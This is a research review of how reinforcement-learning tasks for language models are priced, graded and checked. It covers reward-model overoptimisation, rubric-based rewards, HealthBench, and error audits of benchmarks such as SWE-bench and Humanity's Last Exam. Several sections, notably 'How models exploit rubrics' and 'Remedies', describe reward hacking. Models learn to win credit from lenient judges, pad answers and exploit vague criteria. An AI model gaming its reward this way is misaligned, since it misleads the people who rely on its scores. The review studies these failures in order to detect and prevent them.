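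Training tasks can quickly become too easy to be useful. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero, a version of the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model trained by RL alone, improved from about 55% to 90% accuracy on the hardest problems in a standard mathematics test during one training run. *DAPO* (2025) found that the number of tasks solved in every attempt kept rising during training, so the model learned from less and less of each batch. It addressed this by sampling extra tasks and discarding those with success rates of 0% or 100% before each update. This keeps the batches full only while there are enough harder tasks, which people or another model must write.

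### The cost of grading by hand

Each step of R1-Zero's training used 32 questions, with 16 attempts at each. Over 10,400 steps, that came to 5.3 million attempts in 198 hours, or more than seven a second. The questions came from mathematics, coding and logic, so programs could check the answers. If people had graded them at a minute per answer, about 450 people would have had to be grading at every moment of the run.

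Professional work takes much longer to grade. If a developer has 5,000 slide-deck tasks and the model attempts each one 64 times in each of ten passes through the set, it produces 3.2 million decks. Grading them would cost $168 million if consultants earning $105 an hour spent half an hour on each deck.

If a consultant instead spends ten hours writing a rubric for each task, and a model judge applies it, the 5,000 rubrics cost about $5 million, roughly a thirtieth of the cost of grading by hand. This leaves out the cost of the judge's computing, but the saving would cover a good deal of it. A rubric takes as long to write as 20 decks take to grade by hand, and the judge can use it on all 640 of the model's attempts at the task.

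Grading has to keep pace with the model during training, and with human graders the computers would stand idle for much of the time. The developer could save money by having people grade one batch of attempts and training on those grades repeatedly, but the model would probably end up weaker. *DeepSeekMath* tested something close to this, using programs to check the answers. The researchers trained one small model on correct answers sampled before training began, and another on correct answers that it produced during training. The two did about equally well at first, but the second pulled clearly ahead later, probably because the old answers no longer resembled what the model was producing.

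### What happens when a model trains too hard against a stored judgement

A reward model or rubric reflects the answers that people saw or had in mind when they made it, but RL can lead the model being trained to answers that nobody anticipated. The resulting reward hacking is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in the setting of InstructGPT. Asking people to track the true quality of answers throughout training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its scores the gold scores. They used this model to make 100,000 comparisons between answers, kept a tenth for testing, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion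 parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

They did this with RL and with best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one. In both cases the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. The researchers described the curves with two formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

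$R$ is the gain in gold score. The distance $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original model. The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly further optimisation holds it back. In the best-of-*n* formula, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

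Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in the gold score mainly to answers that are unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after extra words have stopped helping. Random errors in the proxy would not explain the decline. If the proxy score were the gold score plus well-behaved random noise, optimisation would favour some answers because of lucky errors, but the gold score would still rise.

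More human judgement should make a proxy harder to exploit, and in this experiment more comparisons did raise the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training once on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same ones made no difference. Larger reward models also did better. Penalising the model for drifting from the original, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, had about the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the best gold score for a given amount of drift, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

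*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), a newer and larger study, tested how much each additional comparison helps. It used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The largest gain in gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since going from a thousand comparisons to a million multiplies that square root by only about 1.4. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but proportional growth fitted badly in every test. The pattern held even when the researchers added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels.

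The experiment only partly supports the conclusion that buying comparisons in bulk soon becomes a waste of money. Aouad and colleagues enlarged their dataset by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, so they did not test whether some comparisons are worth much more than others. They also selected or reweighted ready-made answers and did not train a model on the scores. In both this study and the earlier one, a model supplied the gold scores, so neither experiment measures the separate error that arises if human graders prefer an answer that only looks good.

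*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a grader's accuracy among the best answers matters much more than its average accuracy over all answers. Once a model reliably writes competent legal memos, a grader that can only tell competent memos from bad ones does little to improve it. Further improvement depends on telling excellent memos from competent ones, which a contractor without legal training would struggle to do.

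The same rise and fall appears with other kinds of grader. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for RL also fits methods that learn from comparisons without training a separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same pattern with rubrics. On medical questions unlike those in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. To detect such problems, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the training grader's marks with the unanimous verdicts of three stronger models. All the graders apply the same rubrics to the same answers, so any gap comes from the grader, not the rubric.

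DeepSeek encountered the problem while training R1. Its reward model for helpfulness gave R1 higher and higher scores as R1's results in programming contests got worse. The company therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of RL. It used no reward models for reasoning tasks, where a program could check the answer.

When no program can check the answers, the developer can stop training early or update the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that collecting new judgements in $k$ rounds, each on the current model's answers, would add $\beta d \log k$ to the gold score, under simplifying assumptions that they did not test. Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from two to four. *DeepSeekMath* did something similar, retraining the reward model on the model's latest attempts, mixed with 10% older data. It needed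 no people because a rule could be used to identify correct mathematical answers. For a legal memo, the new judgements have to come from an expert or another model.

### Does expensive computing justify expensive tasks?

*Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025), written for Mechanize, argues for paying much more per task because faulty tasks waste computing. Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 of computing per task comes from the paper's calculation.

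In their experience, a model produced 100,000 tokens in one attempt at a demanding task in August 2025. This length had been growing about fivefold a year, so they assume 500,000 tokens a year later. At $15 per million tokens, the public price of xAI's Grok 4, one attempt costs $7.50. A group of 64 attempts costs $480, and a laboratory that uses the task in five training runs spends $2,400.

Data and computing are complements, so a shortage of one wastes money spent on the other. A laboratory that spends $2,400 on running a task should not try to save money by buying the task for $100. Erdil and colleagues predicted that laboratories would be paying a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. They expected the work to go to full-time specialists who spend months on it, with less going to cheap contractors and automatic generation.

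Changing only two inputs, the number of attempts and the token count, changes the result by a factor of 20. Erdil and colleagues attribute their figure of 64 attempts to *DeepSeek-R1*, but that paper reports 16. *DeepSeekMath* used 64. The token count was a forecast.

| Tokens per attempt | Attempts per group | Computing per task over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 64 | $2,400 |
| 500,000 | 16 | $600 |
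| 100,000 | 64 | $480 |
| 100,000 | 16 | $120 |

The token price is also debatable. It measures the revenue a laboratory gives up by not selling the computing to customers, so it is the right measure only if customers would have paid that price. DeepSeek puts the cost of the R1-Zero run at $202,000, assuming that processors rent for $2 an hour, or about 61 cents for each group of 16 attempts, compared with Mechanize's $480. The comparison is not quite fair, because R1-Zero solved self-contained problems rather than working for hours in a simulated office, but it shows that the argument applies to long tasks and hardly at all to short ones.

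Even if computing does cost $2,400 per task, the best price for a task depends on how much quality the extra money buys. Suppose that 30% of $200 tasks are unusable and only 5% of $1,000 tasks are. Including computing, each usable task then costs about $3,700 with the cheap kind and $3,600 with the expensive kind, which is nearly the same. If computing costs $600 per task, the figures are about $1,100 and $1,700, and the cheap tasks are clearly better value. These failure rates are invented, and Erdil and colleagues give no real ones. The calculation also overstates the waste from tasks that the model can never solve, since a developer can drop these after the first group. Tasks with a grader that passes bad work are more harmful because their groups look normal.

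Mechanize sells the kind of task the article recommends, and the article ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Prices have only partly matched its forecast. Most tasks still cost $2,000 or less in January 2026, and the range that Mercor's chief executive gave that summer is too wide to show a typical price. The more modest claim, that a serious fault in a long task can cost more than the task itself, is true under most of these assumptions.

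### Are experts scarce, or is their work hard to manage?

If graders have to be this accurate, good ones could be scarce because too few people have the necessary knowledge or because firms cannot organise them and check their work.

Erdil and colleagues lean towards the first explanation because they expect the winning suppliers to be those with deep expertise in a field. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly favoured the second. One founder said the company's revenue was limited only by the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality. A researcher at a newer laboratory said it is hard to find people who can oversee the work, keep contractors motivated and make sure they aren't leaving it to a chatbot. A shortage of accountants or lawyers would not explain another researcher's complaint that suppliers often have a model throw together a copy of a website that is too buggy to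 train on.

Pay and working conditions at Mercor also fit the second explanation better. Dzieza's interviewees saw rates fall and had to compete for tasks, whereas we would expect firms to raise pay and keep workers busy if qualified people were scarce. The interviewees were not a representative sample, and a few specialists earn several times the usual rate, so some fields may well have a shortage.

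One founder interviewed by Barber and Denain saw the large data firms differently, saying that their main value to a laboratory in a hurry is that "they have the guys". Interviewees also said that, besides professional knowledge, a good task writer needs enough experience with the latest models to know where they fail, and an understanding of how people actually use the software in question. Few people have all three, even in a large profession. The shortage is therefore of experienced task writers, and firms can reduce it by training people.

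Brown (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards*, thinks the problem is making tasks by hand at all. He says researchers and experts can spend months refining a few hundred tasks, too few to cover everything users might ask for. He proposes that models search records of real use for tasks, adjust their difficulty, draft rubrics and look for reward hacking, while people decide what the goal is and whether the result is good. His employer, Prime Intellect, sells tools for this kind of training.

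All of these people sell something or work for someone who does, and they tend to diagnose the problem that their own product solves. The interviews are the broadest evidence, and together with the pay reports they suggest that management and quality control are the more likely bottleneck in most fields. If so, better checking tools would let firms get more usable tasks from the experts they already have. In fields with few specialists, they would help less, and laboratories would have to pay more or train their models on fewer tasks.

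## How is an expert's judgement turned into a reward?

In reinforcement learning, a judge model marks each attempt against the expert's rubric, and a formula turns the marks into a reward. Models have improved on medical and scientific questions this way. But the rubric may leave out something the expert cares about, and the judge may give points for things an answer doesn't contain, and models learn to exploit both faults.

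### From criteria to a score

Suppose a doctor asks how much sodium bicarbonate, an alkaline salt, to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours of treatment. A standard formula puts the full requirement at 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but correcting the acidity too fast can cause complications, so a careful doctor starts with about 150. The rubric below adapts one from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), with a heavier and differently worded penalty.

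| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates the full requirement of 780 mEq | 5 | yes | yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 | yes | no |
| Explains that a partial dose avoids correcting too fast | 4 | no | no |
| Recommends giving all 780 mEq at once | −4 | no | yes |
| Total | | 10 | 1 |

During training, the model judge receives the question, the rubric and one attempt, and decides for each criterion whether it applies to the attempt. The reward is the total as a share of the highest possible total. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, a free software package for rubric grading, use this formula:

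$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i > 0} w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the number of points for criterion $i$, and $v_i$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion applies and 0 if not. A negative result counts as 0. The highest possible total is 14, so answer A scores 10/14, or 0.71, and answer B scores 1/14, or 0.07.

Some researchers give points for avoiding an error instead of deducting them for making it. Gunjal and colleagues reword penalties as positive criteria, such as avoiding misinformation. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses a formula that has the same effect. With this method, an answer can earn up to 18 points, so A scores 14/18 (0.78) and B scores 5/18 (0.28). A blank answer scores 4/18 (0.22) because it contains no dangerous advice.

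The points for a blank page usually make no difference under GRPO, which only compares attempts within a group. Both formulas space the attempts in the same proportions, so the advantages are the same. The formulas differ only when an answer's penalties exceed the points it has earned. For example, an answer that recommends the full dose at once and gets nothing else right totals −4. Autorubric's formula raises this to 0, the same score as a blank page, so training doesn't favour saying nothing over giving dangerous advice. The other formula still scores the dangerous answer below a blank page.

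### HealthBench

Many experiments with rubrics rely on HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI released in 2025. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on rubrics, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 health conversations. That is about 185 per physician and ten per conversation. Each criterion is a yes-or-no question that a model judge answers. OpenAI built HealthBench to test models, but some researchers now also train models on part of it.

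The scores are useful only if the judge marks answers much as a physician would, and physicians don't always agree with each other. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared three leading models of early 2026, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, with human graders of medical and scientific answers. The models scored 79 to 81 out of 100 on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria so that a judge can't do well by passing everything. Human graders agreed with one another about as closely on HealthBench and on PRBench, a similar test for law and finance.

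On average, a leading model can grade answers in place of a physician about as well as another physician could. This is not enough for reinforcement learning, because two physicians will often make different mistakes, while a model judge may make the same one every time, and the model in training has thousands of attempts in which to find it.

Training also tends to use cheaper judges because it requires so many marks. The same paper compared several with the majority verdict of the three leading models. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open-weight model from OpenAI, agreed on 92% in both fields but costs substantially more to run. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, agreed on only 62% of the medical criteria, mostly because it passed answers that the leading models failed.

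HealthBench scores are hard to compare because they depend on which model judges the answers. In *Rubric Dropout*, from August 2026, an open model with 8 billion parameters peaked at 31.5% on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 conversations, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Models with 4 billion and 1.7 billion parameters peaked at 28.8% and 20.1%. In one of these runs, GPT-4o-mini ended up scoring the same answers more than twice as high as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did.

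### Training on rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues, who work at the data firm Scale AI, tested whether rubrics could be used to train a model, not just to test it. They assembled about 20,000 medical questions and as many scientific ones. Paying experts to write 40,000 rubrics would have been very expensive, so they used GPT-4o to write the medical rubrics and o3-mini to write the scientific ones. They gave both models a reference answer to each question as a substitute for an expert's guidance. The rubrics had an average of 7.5 criteria, each labelled as one of four types: essential, important, optional or pitfall, meaning an error to avoid.

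The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using GRPO with 16 attempts per question and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They scored the answers in two ways. In the explicit version, the judge marked each criterion separately and a program added up the points, with 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. In the implicit version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer one rating from 1 to 10.

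For comparison, the researchers trained other copies of the model on ratings from judges that had no rubric. One judge saw only the question and the answer, and another also saw the reference answer. They trained another copy with one generic rubric for every question, with criteria such as being concise and containing correct information.

The implicit version did best overall. Compared with ratings from a judge that had neither a rubric nor a reference answer, it raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of difficult science questions. These gains are relative, so a 31% gain would take a score of 20% to about 26%. The implicit version also beat ratings based on a reference answer by a small but consistent margin. The generic rubric did poorly, probably because it didn't cover what each question required.

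The HealthBench gain may overstate the improvement, because GPT-4o-mini graded both the training attempts and the final test. The trained model may have learned to write answers that this particular grader scores highly. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence that the model improved, because multiple-choice answers are either right or wrong.

An expert's weights may also matter less than the worked example suggests. In a separate test on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, the complete rubrics led to a score of 37.2%. Removing the four labels and their weights raised the score to 38.8%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. A broad list of criteria seems to have helped more than exact weights.

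### Should experts or models write the rubrics?

HealthBench includes rubrics written by physicians, so Gunjal and colleagues could also compare these directly with model-written ones. They trained copies of the same small model on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others.

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
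| A judge's rating of the answer alone | 23.9% |
| A judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics by a model alone | 32.0% |
| Rubrics by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics by a model that saw reference answers | 35.9% |

When the model writing the rubrics had reference answers, its rubrics did at least as well as the physicians'. Without them, the score fell by 3.9 points, to 2.8 points below that of the physicians' rubrics. If this holds elsewhere, experts would still need to write or approve good answers, but a model could write the rubrics, which would save a lot of expensive expert time. Scale AI sells expert data, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that expert guidance matters, though not in the finding that a model can write the rubrics.

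The differences at the bottom of the table are too small to show which rubrics are better. In the test of weights described above, o3-mini also wrote the rubrics with reference answers in view, but the score was 37.2% rather than 35.9%. A gap of about one point between two experiments could easily come from chance or small changes in the set-up. The 0.3-point gap between model-only rubrics and a judge's rating against a reference answer calls for the same caution.

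Using a better model to write the rubrics narrowed the gap with physicians. Without reference answers, rubrics written by GPT-4o led to a score of 34.2%, close to the 34.8% from physicians' rubrics, although the training sets differed slightly in size. Rubrics written by Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model led to 31.9%.

Human rubrics show a larger advantage in experiments that test the judging itself. In another test by Gunjal and colleagues, judges chose between a physician-approved answer and a version the researchers had altered. Rubrics helped judges of every size, especially small ones, but rubrics based on reference answers helped more than those a model wrote unaided.

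*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers that are hard to judge, often because the worse answer looks better on the surface. Replacing model-written rubrics with human ones raised the accuracy of leading models by an average of 27%, according to Chen and colleagues. The model-written rubrics tended to cover format and length and to miss unstated requirements, such as whether a plan was feasible or safe. Giving the models more computing power to reason before writing rubrics did not close the gap. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that in medicine, too, models captured the general purpose of a rubric but missed its detailed clinical criteria. Showing them a few sample rubrics helped only modestly, while showing them rubrics for similar questions helped more.

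A poor rubric can be worse than none. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4o judged 55.6% of cases correctly without a rubric, but only 42.9% with rubrics a model had written by a simple method.

These results may be compatible. The training experiments used a small model whose attempts probably differed in obvious ways, and even a mediocre rubric can tell a bad answer from a decent one. RubricBench consists of close calls, where missing a single unstated requirement can reverse the verdict. Stronger models produce more of these close calls, so human rubrics could matter more in training a leading model than they did for Qwen2.5-7B. None of these studies tested that directly.

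It is unclear whether the gap is closing overall, because the 2025 and 2026 experiments used different tasks and measures. In the 2025 experiment, stronger models wrote somewhat better rubrics, and reference answers removed the deficit. The 2026 results still show a large gap on difficult cases.

Some expert judgements may also be hard to put into a rubric at all. In JudgmentBench, a test of legal work, Chen and colleagues compared rubric scores with judgements of which of two documents was better. The ranking from rubric scores correlated at only 0.15 with the true order of quality, while the ranking from comparisons correlated at 0.91. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 would mean no relation. Lawyers may recognise the better memo without being able to list everything that makes it better. For such work, developers might do better with the older method of preference comparisons,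 despite its weaknesses.

Chen and colleagues also describe a mathematical proof that for any fixed, finite list of criteria, there is some standard of quality that the list fails to predict at all. This suggests why one generic list is unlikely to work for every question, though it doesn't show that a list would fail in this way for a physician's or lawyer's standards.

### Partial credit and mixed graders

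Newer work uses rubrics for more than grading finished answers. Because rubrics give partial credit, they can rank attempts by how close they came to succeeding, so the model still learns something when every attempt in a group fails.

In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), Bansal, Amer and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard used partial credit to train a search assistant to rewrite users' questions as better search queries. Experts first graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four criteria: keeping the user's meaning, keeping important names and numbers, being specific, and being well formed. A model judge scored each rewrite 0, 1 or 2 on each criterion. Before training, the researchers checked that the judge ranked rewrites as the experts did. The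 final reward combined the rubric score with an automatic measure of the search results.

The eight attempts in a group received different scores in only 6.5% of groups with a simple pass or fail, compared with 44% with the combined reward. The trained model was up to 6% better at getting a relevant passage into the top three search results. A small amount of expert time might therefore have a large effect, but the experiment used Natural Questions, a public collection of general questions with known answers, so it didn't test whether the method captures a financial expert's judgement. Part of the benefit may also have come from the automatic measure, which gives partial credit too.

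A rubric can also combine a model judge with ordinary programs. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, trained a Qwen model to answer questions about images, using rubrics that several leading models wrote together. When a criterion has a definite answer, such as a time or a number, one model copies the value from the attempt and a program compares it with the correct one. The copying model isn't given the correct value, so it can't just report that value. In the bicarbonate example, a program could check the dose this way, but a model judge would still have to decide whether the explanation was adequate.

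Yu and colleagues also set the whole reward to zero if a response fails any essential criterion, so a model can't make up for a dangerous dose with a clear explanation. Over 15 tests, their method scored between 0.8 and 1.7 points higher than training that checked only the final answer. The gain is modest, but checking final answers already worked well on these tasks.

Rao and Callison-Burch ran a smaller experiment with expert rubrics. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 320 prompts with complicated instructions and an average of seven criteria per prompt. On 81 other prompts, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795. They used those same 81 prompts to choose the best version of the model, so the true gain is probably smaller. When they had the original and trained models write new answers and used a different judge, the gain was 0.023, small enough to be due to chance.

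In the experiment, GPT-4o-mini graded roughly 12,800 training attempts for about $12, or about a tenth of a cent each. At that price, a developer could afford a much better judge for many tasks, although long documents and large training runs would cost more.

### How models exploit rubrics

A model trained against a rubric can hack the reward in two ways. It can find wording that the judge accepts too easily, or it can satisfy every criterion while making the answer worse in ways the rubric doesn't mention. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separated these problems by training a small model with different judges and having three leading models check the results.

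To measure the judge's mistakes, the researchers checked every 25 training steps which criteria it had newly credited the model with meeting. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, all three leading models rejected 39% of these new credits at the start of medical training and 65% by the end. In science, the figure rose from 63% to 75%. By then, most of the model's apparent progress was unearned. Larger models exploited the medical judge in much the same way.

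The unearned points fell into three groups. In 36% of cases, a criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. For example, an answer might recommend 150 mEq of bicarbonate without saying over how many hours. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer never stated, such as by treating a general warning to be careful as an explanation of why a partial dose is safer. In the remaining 29%, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the required point. Better judges made far fewer mistakes, but in almost the same proportions.

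Vague criteria are especially easy to exploit because they appear in many rubrics. *Rubric Dropout* gives the example of a model that opens every answer with a neat bulleted summary. If the judge accepts this as good organisation, the trick earns points on every question whose rubric asks for a well-organised answer.

Even a perfect judge can't make up for what is missing from the rubric. The leading models preferred the model trained with the better judge when they graded answers with the rubric, but preferred the original model when they graded without it. Training had made the answers more complete according to the rubric but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most gains came from criteria that reward an answer for including something, and these gains tended to go with longer answers that made more claims.

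Every criterion in this experiment's rubrics carried positive points, so adding a claim could earn points but never directly cost any, even if the claim was false. The researchers suspect this encouraged padding, but their evidence is a correlation, not a test with different rubrics. The judges that worked without a rubric were also models, so they are not a final authority on quality.

A criterion against long answers helps only if the judge can apply it. On 100 artificial chatbot conversations in *Autorubric*, Gemini 3 Flash recognised 70% of the answers that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long. Padding isn't inevitable, though, since average answer length on the held-out prompts fell by a third in Rao and Callison-Burch's training experiment.

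### Remedies

The simplest remedy for an unreliable judge is a better one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B, and the number of unearned points fell to about a seventh of its previous level. With the new judge, the leading models rejected 15% to 21% of new credits in medicine and 19% to 28% in science, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weaker judge peaked at 29.3% and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the better judge was still improving when training ended at 31.6%. However, the second model's answers had become less accurate and less concise, so a better judge doesn't repair a faulty rubric.

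Developers can also stop training before exploitation outweighs real progress, but they can't use the training judge's scores to decide when, because those scores keep rising. The same paper proposes a measure that needs no judge. The researchers show the model the rubric and have it write ten answers to a question, then calculate how likely it would have been to write those answers without seeing the rubric. As training succeeds, the model should become more likely to write such answers without the rubric. In all four runs, the measure peaked within 100 steps of the point where the leading models' scores were highest. It still wouldn't detect a fault in the rubric, since it only shows how well the model has learned the rubric's criteria.

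*Rubric Dropout* makes the rubric less predictable by hiding a random 30% to 50% of its criteria at each training step. It hides the same criteria for every attempt in a group so that the scores remain comparable. A trick that satisfies only one criterion then no longer earns points at every step. If the rubric states a requirement twice, hiding half the criteria independently removes both copies only about a quarter of the time, so *Rubric Dropout* also tested hiding similar criteria together, which worked better.

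Hiding criteria reduced the damage but did not prevent it. On ResearchQA, a test of scientific questions, the 8-billion-parameter model trained without this remedy peaked at 67.5% and fell to about 46% by the end of training. With criteria hidden, it peaked slightly higher and ended at about 53%. Stopping near the peak would have been far more effective, but finding the peak requires a trustworthy judge, and the one in this experiment cost 20 times as much as the training judge. A developer could still afford to use it on a small test set every 20 steps, as the researchers did.

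Remedies are hard to compare when nobody knows exactly which of the judge's weaknesses a model has found. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore give the judge known biases. They can then see when the model begins to exploit a bias, and compare how easy different biases are to discover and how much a model can gain from each.

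Other researchers try to repair the rubric itself. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for faults before training begins, on the grounds that remedies during training leave those faults in place. Some systems change the rubric during training. Chen and colleagues describe DR Tulu, a model for research tasks, whose training adds rules against new tricks as they appear. This solves the problem of a fixed target, but whoever or whatever writes the new rules has to notice when a high-scoring answer is bad.

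Experts might be most useful for writing pitfalls, the rubric items that penalise likely mistakes. When Gunjal and colleagues removed all the pitfalls from their model-written rubrics, the score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that the pitfalls made no difference because models are bad at predicting which mistakes matter, a task that often takes professional experience. A physician who has seen doctors correct a patient's abnormal blood level too quickly would know to penalise that mistake, but the experiment did not test physician-written pitfalls.

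## How reliable is the work of the experts?

Expert work can be unreliable for three reasons. An expert may make a mistake, such as recording the wrong answer. Two competent experts may disagree because the question has no single right answer. And an expert may approve a bad answer because it looks good. Audits of well-known test sets have found faults in a quarter or more of the questions. How much errors harm training depends largely on whether they are random or follow a pattern that a model can learn.

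### Mistakes in test sets

Outsiders can rarely check the tasks that data firms sell, so the best evidence on mistakes comes from public test sets.

FrontierMath is a collection of original problems by expert mathematicians, and a typical one takes a researcher several hours. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that, after people checked the problems, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 and removed 12, or 42% in all. The hardest problems were no worse than the rest, with faults in 19 of 50.

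Expert mathematicians had vetted the problems without catching these errors. Errors could go unnoticed even after publication. The forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that the first public example problem contained a formula that made no sense. The problem's author confirmed this in a reply and thanked the writer for noticing.

SWE-bench tests programming. Each task comes from a real bug report in a public code repository, and the model's fix must pass tests that the model can't see. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, with three engineers for each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious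 flaws in 59.4% of the 138. That is about 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the 500 are flawed.

Most of the flawed tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name is not in the task description, so a programmer who fixes the problem but chooses another name fails.

OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision on each, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of the 731). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Neither group looked closely at the 445 tasks that the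 filter had passed, so the true figure could be higher. However, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, found only 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable, not counting tasks whose tests are too easy to pass.

Humanity's Last Exam has the most thorough outside checks. Nearly 1,000 experts wrote its 2,500 questions, with $500,000 in prizes for the best ones (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). The organisers accepted a question only if leading models failed it, and reviewers with graduate degrees then examined it. But according to a forum post, *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025), reviewers did not have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if this would take more than five minutes.

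FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for scientists, used a literature-search agent and independent experts to check the 321 chemistry and biology questions without images in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that only five atoms of it have ever been made, that it would probably be a solid, and that papers on the subject don't count it as terrestrial matter.

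In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-examined all 2,500 questions for Alibaba. They approved 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The number of repairs overstates the number of wrong answers, because some repairs changed only the written explanation. The test scores allow a better estimate. Models gained 7 to 10 percentage points on the whole repaired test, and 30 to 40 points on questions where the problem or the answer had changed. For most of the models, the overall gain was about 26% of the gain on those questions, which suggests that roughly a quarter of all the questions had a faulty problem or answer. Models helped to find and repair the errors, so some corrections may favour answers that models tend to give, although experts made the final decisions.

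The way the organisers chose questions helps explain the errors. They recorded over 70,000 attempts to submit a question that models would fail, and about 13,000 succeeded. Suppose each attempt was a different question and only 5% had a wrong official answer. Models would rarely match those wrong answers, so nearly all 3,500 faulty questions would pass the filter and make up about 27% of the 13,000.

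Data firms face the same difficulty when a laboratory orders only tasks that current models fail. Their blind solves should catch many of the errors that a five-minute review misses. A firm that skips blind solves to save money will probably deliver a high share of broken tasks, and that share will grow as models improve and fail fewer of the sound tasks.

### When experts disagree

Some faults have no correction that every expert would accept. In the problematic part of Humanity's Last Exam, Zhai and colleagues could usually decide whether a mathematical answer was right, but they marked roughly two thirds to three quarters of the answers in engineering and the humanities as uncertain. Experts can disagree even about proofs. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* describes mathematicians who met at Harvard to grade proofs written by AI. They passed a proof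 if its flaws were minor and easy to repair, as many journals do, but some proofs were so borderline that the final scores were slightly uncertain.

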